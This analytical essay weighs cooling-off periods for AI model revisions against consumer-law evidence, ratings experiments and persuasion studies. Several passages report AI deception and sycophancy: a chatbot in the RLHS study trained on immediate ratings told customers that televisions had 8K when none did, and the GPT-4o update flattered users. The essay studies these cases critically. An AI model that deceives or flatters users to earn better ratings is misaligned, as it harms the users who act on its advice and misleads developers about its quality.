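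Two versions of the idea survive these objections. A law or a contract could give users the right to go back to the old model, much as a buyer can cancel a purchase. Or a developer could commit itself to a waiting period, like a person who never buys a car on the first visit to a dealer. Rizzo and Whitman's complaint about ignorant regulators would not apply to a self-imposed rule, although the developer might still misjudge its users.

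A man who asks a chatbot whether to confront his brother about money may enjoy hearing that he is right, but the advice will also affect his brother, who can't rate it. The ratings also leave out users who noticed nothing wrong. The model of Camerer and colleagues compares one person's benefit today with the same person's benefit after a delay, so it can't account for how a revision can please one user by harming someone else.

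Harm to other people makes a careless revision more serious, but it also makes delay more serious when the current model is causing the harm. A buyer who waits a week for a convertible bears the inconvenience, while a developer who waits a week to correct dangerous advice leaves other people at risk. The comparison with consumer law also holds despite this difference, but only if the rule treats harmful behavior separately from matters of taste.

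Cooling-off laws protect consumers from sellers who profit by pressuring them. When users protest against a revision to an AI's behavior, the customers are pressuring the company. A waiting period would then resemble a law that let a vacuum cleaner company wait two weeks before considering complaints because angry customers had upset its staff. The analogy with consumer protection therefore doesn't justify delaying a response to complaints.

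Users can be hasty in both praise and complaints, but the consumer-law argument supports waiting much more strongly before a developer acts on praise than before it acts on complaints. A flattering model is in the salesman's position, and the developer profits if its users stay.

### Waiting as an excuse

A developer that doesn't want to change its model could use a waiting period to stall. It could tell users that it was listening and that its policy required two weeks of reflection. By the end of that period, journalists would be covering other stories and some of the angriest customers would have left. The developer could then describe the drop in complaints as acceptance, although people also stop complaining when they think nobody will respond.

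A waiting period might have delayed OpenAI's correction of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and encouraged them to act on impulse. If a mandatory 14-day delay had started on April 27, when OpenAI first acted against the flattery, this behavior would have continued until May 11.

The developer would also decide which revisions counted as responses to users. If it wanted to shorten a model's answers to save computing power, it could call the change an efficiency measure and make it immediately, even if users also seemed to like shorter answers. If users asked for longer answers, which take more computing power, it could classify the change as a response to users and wait. A rule that depends on the developer's stated motive would therefore delay the changes the developer likes least.

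Defenders of a waiting period can partly answer this objection by pointing out that consumer law also sets deadlines for the stronger party, such as a deadline for paying refunds. A rule for AI could require the developer to publish a decision, with reasons, on the day the wait ends. The developer could still reject the complaints, but could no longer let them lapse unanswered. The rule could also cover every revision of a certain kind, such as a change in tone, whatever the reason for it.

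Defenders can also point out that cooling-off rules already allow for urgent cases, as with the FTC's emergency waiver. Someone whose heating fails in January can waive the right to cancel, so an installer can fit a new furnace that day without risking a cancellation after the work is done. A waiting rule for AI could likewise let a developer act immediately when a model is giving dangerous advice.

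However, the FTC lets the buyer, not the seller, declare the emergency. An AI developer that declared its own emergency would be acting as both buyer and seller. An outside safety body could confirm the claim, but perhaps not within hours. A workable compromise would let the developer act first and have the outside body review its reasons afterward, with the power to end the exemption if they proved false.

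In an ordinary market without a cooling-off law, people make their own choices, and the economists Rizzo and Whitman would rather trust those. The best reply is that an AI developer that revises a model for everyone has already chosen on its users' behalf. Whether it acts in one day or in 14, it has to guess which of their preferences are genuine and how long they will last. Rizzo and Whitman wrote about governments, but their argument counts against a hasty revision as much as a delayed one. If anything, it supports letting users choose between versions themselves.

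## Whether time improves judgment

Supporters and critics of cooling-off periods disagree first of all about whether people judge better after a wait. Economists have tested this with games, shopping and dull chores, and computer scientists have recently asked people to rate the same AI answers twice. Second judgments often differ from first ones, but it is harder to tell whether they are better, and whether the wait itself or something that happened during it changed them.

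### Anger over an unfair offer

The ultimatum game is a common test of how people react to unfairness. One player, the proposer, offers a stranger, the responder, a share of €10. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Most people reject offers as low as €1, although a responder who cared only about money would accept them. They give up a little money to deny the proposer much more.

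In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that a wait of about ten minutes raised acceptance of low offers from under 20% to between 60% and 80%. The players were 168 students at Maastricht University. Every responder saw the offer immediately, but half answered it before filling in a questionnaire and half answered afterward. The wait raised acceptance of €1 from zero to 66% and of €2 from 16% to 75%. The questionnaire's topic, which might be favorite colors, intelligence-test puzzles or social justice, made no detectable difference. The effect of the wait is large, but each group had only 42 responders, and not all of them received low offers.

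*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a larger experiment, in which waiting a whole day had much less effect. It recruited 1,250 people online, and proposers could offer responders either an even split or 2 out of 10. Responders decided at once and only then learned that they could reconsider. They gave their final decision after receiving an email 24 hours later. Some pairs played for cash. Others played for lottery tickets worth €1 each on average, with six prizes of €500, which made the stakes feel higher. The table covers the responders who received the unfair offer of 2.

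| Playing for | Responders | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours | Switched to accepting | Switched to rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% | 11 | 3 |
| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% | 9 | 6 |

Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when people think the stakes are high. The fall among lottery players was statistically significant, but it was only about four percentage points larger than the fall among cash players, so the evidence that the two groups differ is weak. The last two columns show that about as many cash players as lottery players changed their minds, but the cash players' changes more nearly cancelled out, so a wait can change many decisions without moving the average very far.

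When they made their final decision a day later, responders with the unfair offer still reported more anger and envy than those with an even split, and the levels were similar for cash and tickets. Nine of the 11 lottery players who switched to accepting explained that two tickets were better than none. They had apparently reconsidered the prize while still resenting the offer.

One possible reason ten minutes had more effect than 24 hours is that Grimm and Mengel made participants wait before deciding, while Oechssler and colleagues let them reverse a decision they had already made. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that participants' reluctance to reverse a rejection may have hidden part of the effect. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their offers and settings. If it is right, a developer that collects a rating today and another in two weeks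 will see less change than one that first asks in two weeks.

Waiting doesn't change every decision about money. Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues (2018) reported that time to reflect made no difference in dictator games, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. The player dividing the money has no insult to get over. They also reported no difference in games that tempt players to cheat.

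### Whether accepting is the better judgment

Accepting a €2 offer earns the responder €2, which is a reason to prefer the delayed decision, but rejecting it punishes a greedy proposer, and the threat of rejection keeps offers fair. At the acceptance rates Grimm and Mengel observed, a proposer would have earned most by offering €5 to responders who answered at once, but only €1 to those who had to wait. If everyone waited before answering, responders would probably receive worse offers.

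Grimm and Mengel do not assume that the later decision is the true one. They ask why, if it is, people under no time pressure decide differently at first, and what that first decision reflects. Perhaps the responder's opinion of the offer stays the same and only the willingness to give up money to reject it fades. The continuing anger in the 24-hour experiment fits this explanation.

The same doubt applies to complaints about AI. A subscriber who cancels over an unpopular revision loses a service that may still be useful, just as a responder who rejects €2 loses the money. After two weeks, many would let the matter go and keep subscribing. A developer that could count on this would have less reason to avoid unpopular revisions. A drop in complaints after a wait is therefore weak evidence that the first complaints were wrong.

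### Postponed purchases and chores

Shopping experiments are closer to what cooling-off laws regulate. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) had about 2,000 Americans imagine buying one of ten bestselling products. Most saw a sales message beside the product, such as a warning that only five were left. Participants rated their urge to buy from 1 to 7. Before rating it again, some watched a two-minute video, some listed reasons for and against buying, and others counted the 1s in a grid of digits.

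People who saw a "limited time" message and then watched the video had an average urge of 4.32, compared with 5.30 for people who saw the same message and had no task. The video also lowered the urge among people who saw claims that the product was in high demand (4.71 against 5.27). It made no significant difference for those who saw low-stock warnings or customer testimonials.

These results only weakly support a waiting period, because nobody spent any money and the delay was very short, at two minutes. The larger problem is that Sin and colleagues asked the comparison groups only once. The urge to buy fell between the first and second ratings in every group that had a task, even the one that counted digits. Perhaps any interruption helps, or people may give a lower number when asked the same question again. A developer that asks users to rate an answer twice has the same problem and needs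 a group that gives its second rating immediately.

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) ran a better-controlled test. They paid 122 online workers $20 to count the zeros in tables of digits, and let them divide the tables between two one-hour work periods. A worker could always finish by doing 40 tables in the first hour. Workers who left all the tables for the second hour usually had to do more, up to 60. The pay and session length were the same either way, so the only benefit of procrastinating was an earlier rest.

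One group of workers chose as soon as they saw the options. A second group saw the options, then waited an hour before choosing. A third group also waited an hour, but saw the options only when the hour was over. A fourth group chose as soon as they saw the options, but for work that would begin an hour later.

| What the workers did | Average number of tables assigned to the first work period |
|---|---|
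| Saw the options and chose at once | 30.4 |
| Saw the options, waited an hour, then chose | 35.4 |
| Waited an hour, then saw the options and chose at once | 29.1 |
| Saw the options and chose at once, for work an hour later | 31.6 |

Only workers who could think about the options during the hour made clearly different choices. They put all the work in the first period nearly three quarters of the time, compared with 46% for those who chose at once. Waiting an hour without the options had no such effect, so the passage of time and getting used to waiting can't explain the result. It's also clearer here than in the ultimatum game which choice is better, since it's hard to see what most people would gain by counting 60 tables instead of 40 for the same money.

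A laboratory version with 72 people, who could not use phones or talk to each other, produced a similar effect. Immediately after choosing, participants answered three trick questions they had not seen before. Those who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers, and the others 1.97. The wait had made people more careful about the choice they had been considering, but not more careful in general.

Imas and colleagues then tested a waiting period at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for a bag of flour. The coupon gained another bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon immediately, 25% took a single bag on the first day. Of those who had to wait until the next day for the first bag, 9% took just one bag. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first group was already in the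 store when they could redeem the coupon, while the others had to come back.

Together, these experiments suggest that waiting helps people who know what they will have to decide. A developer that contacts users without warning after two weeks puts them in the same position as the workers who waited with nothing to think about. To put users in the other workers' position, it would have to tell them at the first rating that it would ask again and what it would ask about.

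### Ratings before and after the outcome

A user who rates an AI's advice immediately has to guess how following it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives training a bad target, because the advice influences the guess. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second AI model simulates the outcome of following the advice, and a person gives a hindsight rating after learning that outcome.

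They define the user's true benefit as everything that follows from the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, r is how good that is for the user, and γ gives later results less weight. The sum starts when the conversation ends. The two ratings estimate the average of U in different ways:

Foresight value = average of U over the states that the user believes in after the conversation

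Hindsight value = average of U over the states that a separate model of the world predicts

A chatbot can raise the foresight value, but not the hindsight value, by changing what the user believes, provided that the separate model never sees the conversation. That model may be wrong about the world, but its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so exaggerating does not raise the hindsight value.

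Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable set would be worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the shop's chatbot claims that a set has 8K and she is 90% sure of it, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.8. If the chatbot admits that no set has 8K, she buys nothing and gets 0. She would therefore rate the lie above the honest answer if asked immediately, but below it once she had plugged the set in and found that it was unsuitable.

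Liang and colleagues simulated such a shop. It had ten product categories, and in each conversation the customer chose among three items, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask. A larger language model played the customer, predicted the outcomes and judged which of two conversations had gone better. Each training set contained 10,000 of these comparisons. Buying an unsuitable item scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable item, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

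As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers became more satisfied, but their true benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K when neither did. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none of the televisions had it. Satisfaction and benefit also diverged when the chatbots recommended restaurants and university courses.

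The study then tested the shop's chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked one of the chatbots about the items. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The study used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

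| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | True benefit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost equal, and the difference between them became clear only with the outcome. A developer who compared them in an A/B test of immediate satisfaction would have found no reason to prefer the honest one.

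This is the best evidence so far that a second rating can be better than a first, because the ratings can be checked against an objective score. But the buyers changed their ratings after learning a new fact in the same session, not after a cooling-off period. They would have learned nothing by waiting two weeks for a television that hadn't arrived. The products were also imaginary, and a missing feature is easy to verify, whereas users have no comparable way to verify that a chatbot is too cold.

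### Second thoughts in everyday use

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied second ratings outside a simulated shop. Their browser extension, BITE, prompted people to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. When it later detected an email on the same subject, such as a hotel confirmation after a conversation about a trip, it displayed the original question and answer and prompted them for a second rating.

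Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. More than two thirds of all the recorded conversations were about homework.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | .068 |
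| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | .083 |

Ratings of all five qualities got worse, which for harmfulness means a higher rating. Only the change in trust was statistically significant by the usual standard (a p-value below .05). With five independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is about 23%, and only eight people gave ratings, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence because ChatGPT had described it. A colleague replied that the policy no longer existed, and another source confirmed this. Another participant followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to understand it and ended up with less food than expected, though that conversation was not rated. Participants generally credited results, outside sources and reminders of what they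 had originally asked.

One did credit time, writing that "with more time to sit with it" he had been able to reflect on an answer's accuracy, and he raised his ratings. But his browsing record showed that he had consulted several research papers in between, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of time.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the second ratings were more accurate. Participants may have come to expect more of the chatbots. They may also have shown hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable after it has happened. For example, a student who gets a bad grade may blame a chatbot's answer that was reasonable given what she had asked.

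### Time, information and outcomes

Suppose a tenant, furious with her landlord, asks a chatbot whether he may keep her deposit. It assures her that he may not, and she loves the answer. By the next day she has calmed down and notices that the chatbot mostly echoed her anger. She needed only time to see this. Looking up the law might have taken her five minutes. If she writes to the landlord, she may learn a month later that her lease contains an exception. A 14-day wait would give her enough time to calm down and more than enough to check the law, if she thought of doing so, but it would end before the landlord replied.

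The experiments only partly separate the effects of time, information and outcomes. The workers who waited an hour without seeing their options had time but nothing to consider, and they chose much like those who did not wait. The buyers in the simulated shop learned an outcome without waiting, and their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell by more than a point. BITE's users had all three at once.

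None of these studies had people rate an AI answer again after a wait in which they learned nothing new. A developer could test this cheaply by telling half of a group of users how the advice turned out, then collecting second ratings from half of the informed users and half of the uninformed users immediately, and from the rest two weeks later. If ratings fell by a point among the informed users at both times and barely changed among the others, then waiting would matter only because it gives people time to learn more.

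For practical advice, the evidence already favors checking the answer or its outcome over waiting. A developer can compare the answer with a reliable source, ask users what happened, or simulate the result during training, and only asking users takes their time. The case for waiting is stronger for tone, because there is little to look up and often no clear outcome, but there is no direct evidence on tone from AI ratings.

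### Getting used to it, forgetting and leaving

A second rating can also change for reasons unrelated to better judgment, such as habituation, in which people stop noticing something because they meet it every day. Suppose 60% of users object to a model's new, curt style on the first day and only 35% do two weeks later. Users may just have got used to being treated curtly, but the developer might conclude that their anger has passed.

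The developer could find out more by giving some of the original users the old version for those two weeks. If 55% still objected to the new style when asked again, time alone would account for only five points of the fall, and use for the other 20. Use can teach people something, such as how to ask for a longer answer, or it can dull their reaction. To tell which had happened, the developer could show users unlabeled answers from both versions side by side. Those who had just stopped noticing the new style would probably still choose the old one.

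Forgetting is a problem even after two days. BITE's participants had to reconstruct what they had asked and which parts of the answer they had used, and the extension helped by showing them the conversation again. Without that reminder, a user asked about a two-week-old answer may instead rate the chatbot as a whole or a more recent answer. A developer can measure the problem by showing the original answer to only half of its respondents. However, a reminder may also bring back the mood in which the person first read the answer.

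Surveying people can itself make them more critical. One participant in BITE said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily chatbots affirm their users. Her judgment may well have improved as a result, but ordinary users, who aren't surveyed every day, would not have changed in the same way.

Dropouts can distort second ratings too, but they hardly mattered in the 24-hour ultimatum experiment, because 93% of responders came back both among those who had accepted the unfair offer and among those who had rejected it. BITE had far more gaps, with two ratings for only 71 of 182 conversations. Trust fell in 32 of those 71, or 45%. Across all 182, the share could be anywhere from 18%, if trust fell in none of the other 111 conversations, to 79%, if it fell in all of them. Follow-ups also depended on a matching email, so the extension missed advice that users ignored or acted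 on without writing to anyone.

A user who gives one star has often had an unusually bad experience or day, so their next rating will tend to be closer to their normal one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer that follows up only with its angriest users will see their ratings improve even if nobody has reconsidered anything. The most satisfied users' ratings will fall for the same reason. Following up with a random sample of all users avoids the problem.

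### Whether persuasion wears off

A chatbot can also change what its users believe, and a waiting period corrects for that only if the change fades before the period ends. Researchers have measured how long the influence of persuasive chatbots lasts, mostly on political and moral opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) followed up British adults one month after they had discussed a political issue with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained. If the effect faded at a steady rate, 62% to 67% of it would have remained after two weeks. Less would have remained if it faded faster at first, but much of the influence would probably still have outlasted a 14-day wait.

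Most of AI's persuasive effect wears off over several months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's agreement with a policy by about 13 percentage points on a 100-point scale, more than championship debaters did. When they contacted 2,782 people again after five to ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained. The chatbots also persuaded people to donate to charity, but Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. Waiting several months would therefore remove most of this influence, but many AI models are replaced or revised before then.

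Other changes had not faded after about two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to make their judgments harsher or more lenient. On a scale from 1 to 9, the ratings it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately and were 4.7 about two weeks later. Those it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0.

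Regression to the mean is a serious worry with this design. The chatbot argued for harsher judgments when the first rating was below 5 and for more lenient ones when it was above 5, and extreme ratings drift in the same directions on their own. The same people also discussed other cases with a neutral chatbot, and the average rating for those cases stayed flat, but that could happen even if high ratings fell and low ones rose. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Only 47 people took part in the follow-up, so the result still needs to be repeated with a larger group.

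In earlier research, people's conformity to other humans' opinions typically disappeared within about three days. The FTC's cooling-off period of three business days would suit that kind of influence fairly well. But if a chatbot's influence lasts for weeks, a period that works against a salesman may be too short for AI.

Lasting influence isn't always harmful. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested conversations that encouraged people to reflect on the limits of their knowledge. Among 400 participants, the increase in humility was as large after 14 days as it was initially. A developer that treated every lasting change in its users as manipulation would also classify this increase as manipulation.

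These studies measured opinions about politics, morality and oneself, and none tested whether people's liking for a chatbot's answers fades. Liking may well fade faster than a political opinion backed by arguments. It may also last longer in people who use the chatbot every day.

Asking users whether a chatbot has swayed them is unlikely to reveal whether it did. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

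## Whether people use the time they are given

A right to cancel protects buyers only if they use it, or if sellers behave better because buyers might cancel. In American surveys since the 1960s, very few buyers have cancelled, but European shoppers return a lot of what they order online.

### Forty years of few cancellations

The earliest study, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1969, surveyed Connecticut dealers about a state law that gave buyers one day to cancel. Only seven dealers said any customer had used the law, and only two of them had seen it happen more than three times. Legal Aid lawyers reported no client coming to them for advice within the day. According to Sovern's review of this early research, the study predicted that a three-day period would achieve little more.

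In 1981, seven years after the FTC's three-day rule took effect, the agency sponsored two further surveys. The Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 consumers. In the previous year, 16% had bought something from a door-to-door seller, 31% at a sales party and 12% from a salesperson at work. All of these purchases should have come with the right to cancel, but none of the buyers had used it. This result is consistent with a true cancellation rate of up to about 1%, which could easily produce no cases among a few hundred buyers.

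Walker Research interviewed 112 executives of direct-selling companies. The 100 who gave an estimate put cancellations within three days at 0.3% of all contracts, including any that had nothing to do with the rule. The 47 who knew of such cancellations reported an average rate of 6%, and a few put theirs at 20% or more. Both figures can be right because the largest companies dominate the overall rate. If one company cancels 1,000 contracts out of a million and another cancels 100 out of 1,000, the combined rate is 0.11%, even though the second company loses one sale in ten. The national rate can therefore be low even if some sellers' customers often change their minds. The estimates were also rough, since 35% of the executives either didn't know whether their company had cancellations or said that distributors handled them.

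Sovern's own survey is the most recent of the four. In 2010 his research assistants called 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period, and 200 answered questions. Of these, 155 said they gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel. Among those 155 businesses, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, another 29% said that fewer than 1% did, and only 3% said that a tenth or more did.

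Some sellers also told customers about the right in person, and they reported more cancellations.

| Share of buyers who cancel, according to the seller | Sellers who gave only the written notice (51) | Sellers who also told buyers (106) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 27% |
| Some, but fewer than 1% | 27% | 30% |
| At least 1% | 20% | 43% |

The difference is statistically significant, and one seller who kept quiet about the right to cancel said that by mentioning it "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". But the bottom row exaggerates the effect. Eleven sellers gave vague answers such as "very few", which Sovern counted as 1% to 5%, and all eleven were among those who told their buyers. If they meant less than 1%, the 43% falls to about 33%. The top row doesn't have this problem.

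The survey also can't show that telling buyers about their right to cancel caused the cancellations. One contractor mentioned the right when a customer was "hemming and hawing", and hesitant customers are more likely to cancel whatever the contractor says. Small businesses also complicate the comparison, because if 1% of customers cancel, a contractor who has sold only 50 jobs has a 61% chance of never having had a cancellation.

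The survey's response rate was 10.7%, so the worst sellers may have declined to take part. Sovern thinks the businesses willing to help a researcher were probably more conscientious than the rest. Fourteen of them mentioned, without being asked, that other sellers used high-pressure methods or had drawn customer complaints. The survey also left out door-to-door sellers, for whom lawmakers wrote the rules, because they had become too rare to survey. Nearly all the respondents were home improvement contractors, and the others were gyms. In 1968 the FTC's chairman put the number of door-to-door sellers at about two million. By 2012 the official count was 6,650, including street vendors and newspaper sellers.

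### Why so few buyers cancel

Many buyers did not regret their purchase. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% said they were very satisfied with it and only 8% said they were not at all satisfied. Many sellers also offered their own refunds, and a buyer with a 30-day guarantee does not need to cancel within three days. Of the 43 executives in the Walker survey whose companies had allowed cancellations before the FTC rule, 86% said their companies had given customers more than three days.

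Other buyers couldn't have known in time that they would regret the purchase. Almost 82% of the buyers in the consumer survey received their goods after the three days had ended, and only seven buyers said they were dissatisfied before the product arrived. The *Yale Law Journal* study had already identified this as the main weakness of Connecticut's one-day period, since most buyers don't reconsider until they have the goods.

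Knowing about the right to cancel is not enough to make consumers use it. About 43% of the consumers knew without prompting that they had three days to cancel. Another 41% said they knew when the interviewer described the rule, though some may have just been agreeing with the interviewer. Four in five buyers said they were told about the right before they agreed to buy, but they still didn't use it.

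The survey also asked dissatisfied buyers why they had done nothing. Most (63%) said they weren't that dissatisfied, 27% thought complaining wouldn't do any good, 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson, and 19% found it too much trouble. These figures come from only 28 people, but some of them still worried about offending the salesperson days after the visit, even though the rule was supposed to free them from that pressure.

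People may also fail to cancel because, as Eidenmüller points out, they value a thing more once they own it. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch, people were given either a coffee mug or a candy bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap it for the other. The effect can occur without possession. Sankar Sen and Eric Johnson found that people preferred a restaurant more once they held a coupon for it. A buyer who has signed for a vacuum cleaner may likewise begin to think of it as theirs before it arrives. People also overestimate how likely they are to use a right to cancel, so they may sign a contract because they can cancel it, and then not do so.

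Hoeppner argues that sellers take advantage of people's desire to act consistently with what they have already done. A seller who faces a cooling-off period has a reason to secure a commitment that will outlast it, for example by getting customers to fill in the sales agreement themselves, because a contract in one's own handwriting is harder to back out of. The psychologist Robert Cialdini observed sales organizations doing this in response to cooling-off laws. Hoeppner predicts from theory that too many people will sign doorstep contracts and too few will cancel them. Low cancellation rates are consistent with this prediction, but equally consistent with customers being satisfied.

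Giving people more time may not help if they forget to act. Nguyen (2025), in *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer*, models a free trial that turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels. Customers in the model soon know whether they want the service, but remembering to cancel by the deadline takes mental effort. Longer trials require more effort because a task due in three months is easier to forget than one due tomorrow. The company therefore makes more money from people who forget when the trial is longer, but some customers don't sign up because they know they might forget.

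The company has to balance the two effects. Suppose 1,000 people who don't want to continue after the trial would sign up for a week's trial, and 10% of them would forget to cancel and pay $30. The company would earn $3,000. With a 60-day trial, 40% would forget. The company would then earn $6,000 if 500 people still signed up, but $2,400 if only 200 did.

Nguyen cites a field experiment with more than two million newspaper readers as evidence for both effects. Many readers whose trials renewed automatically stayed subscribed while hardly reading the paper. Yet 24% to 36% fewer people accepted a trial that renewed automatically than one that ended by itself. Cooling-off periods differ from trials in that a buyer who already regrets a purchase can cancel on the first day, however long the period lasts. More time harms that buyer only if it encourages them to put off cancelling. Still, the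 model gives a reason to doubt that people who have already made up their minds will cancel much more often with 14 days than with three.

Hoeppner would reverse the default, so that a doorstep contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it. Donald Elberson, a New York consumer advocate, had supported a similar proposal at the FTC's hearings in 1971. Sellers who keep the sale when the buyer does nothing have no reason to mention the deadline. Under Hoeppner's rule they would lose the sale, so they would make sure the buyer remembered. But some buyers who want the goods would lose them because they forgot to confirm, and sellers allowed to send reminders might also pester buyers.

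### The case that the threat is enough

Few cancellations could also mean that the rules work. If the right to cancel led sellers to give up hard selling, buyers would have little reason to use it. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, Sovern accepted that low use might mean businesses were offering better deals, or that the rules had no effect.

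Officials in the early 1970s believed that cooling-off laws deterred abusive sales practices. The president of the Maryland Consumers Association told the FTC that his group had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect in July 1970. An assistant attorney general in Massachusetts reportedly said that complaints had virtually ceased, and a Utah official had seen disreputable dealers leave the state or improve their methods. These reports are consistent, but none compares a state that had a cooling-off law with a similar one that didn't. Complaints might have fallen because officials were paying the trade more attention, or because the worst firms had moved to neighboring states.

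Other witnesses disagreed. Richard Goodman of the direct-selling company C.H. Stuart said that dishonest firms didn't change their behavior because they could tolerate an occasional cancellation. The earlier example supports his claim. With a $100 profit per sale and a $40 cost per return, one cancellation in 100 sales reduces a $10,000 profit by only $140. Cancellations would deter these firms only if pressured buyers canceled much more often than that.

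Evidence from Michigan suggests that few buyers used the time they were given. Among 68 people who complained to the state's consumer council about door-to-door sales, only seven had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. However, this sample leaves out buyers who cancelled and got a refund, since they had nothing to complain about.

If fear of the law had made sellers behave, one might expect many cancellations at first, while they were still using their old pitches. Connecticut's law was at most about four years old when the Yale study appeared, and dealers there reported almost no cancellations. This evidence isn't decisive, because the one-day cancellation period may have been too short for anyone to cancel.

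The 1981 consumer survey has the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because only some states had cooling-off laws for telephone sales. In states with a law, 76.6% of telephone buyers were very satisfied, compared with 69.6% in states without one. The difference is consistent with deterrence, but the samples were small and the states may have differed in other ways. Executives in the Walker survey were divided about the FTC rule. When asked about benefits to the industry, 17% mentioned an end to high-pressure sales, but only 4% mentioned this as a benefit to their own company.

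Even a weak deterrent might be worth having if it costs businesses little. In 2010, 83% of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about costs said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. When the FTC asked for comments on its rule in 2009, the only merchant who objected sold fresh fish, and pointed out that a customer could cancel and keep the fish because nobody would want it back weeks later.

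An ineffective rule can do harm beyond what it costs companies. In *Can Cost-Benefit Analysis Help Consumer Protection Laws?*, Sovern (2014) argues that lawmakers who think they have solved a problem are less likely to try something better. He contrasts rules that work only if consumers act with rules that work regardless. A ban on lying to debtors protects people who have never heard of it. Restaurant hygiene grades may do the same if owners clean their kitchens to avoid displaying a bad one, although studies disagree about whether the grades have improved public health.

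### Heavy use and abuse in Europe

German shoppers often use their right of withdrawal. In the survey that Eidenmüller cites, they sent back more than a quarter of the shoes and clothing they bought at a distance, many times the rate at which American homeowners cancel contracts with builders. The shoppers had the goods in hand, had a practical reason to return them, and did not have to disappoint a salesman. American shops had no legal duty to take goods back, yet returns were 8.77% of sales in 2012. This fits the view that buyers use the period mainly to try the product. The comparison between shoppers and homeowners is loose, though, because their purchases differ in more than the law that applies to them.

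People may also return goods more often when the law gives them the right than when sellers accept returns voluntarily. Borges and Irlenbusch (2007), in *Fairness Crowded Out by Law*, report that the share of goods returned in Germany rose drastically after the country introduced a withdrawal law for distance sales, even though most sellers had already accepted returns. They suspected that buyers show some restraint when a seller is being generous, but not when they are using a legal right.

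To test this, Borges and Irlenbusch set up a market with five sellers and 25 buyers who played for real money. In one version, each seller decided whether to accept returns. In a second, the law required sellers to accept them, and in a third, the law still required it but buyers paid a small amount for each return. Buyers could exploit the right by ordering something, using it and sending it back, or by ordering two variants of a product knowing that only one would suit them. If the likelier variant has a 70% chance of being right, then 30% of the time, ordering both saves the buyer a second order. But the seller has to take back an item every time, instead of 30% of the time.

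Buyers exploited sellers less when the sellers had voluntarily offered the right of return, and the small return cost made little difference. Borges and Irlenbusch describe the first result only as an indication. Buyers could also choose their seller when the right was voluntary, whereas the experimenters assigned them one when it was compulsory, and people may be kinder to a seller they have picked.

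The online withdrawal function that the EU has required since June 2026 will help show how much the effort of withdrawing affects whether people do it. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises shops that they may not make customers log in to reach the function and must let them withdraw from part of an order. If withdrawals of the same kinds of goods rise after June 2026, the most likely reason is that inconvenience had been stopping some buyers. A rise could also include more abuse, so a regulator would need to know the condition of the returned goods.

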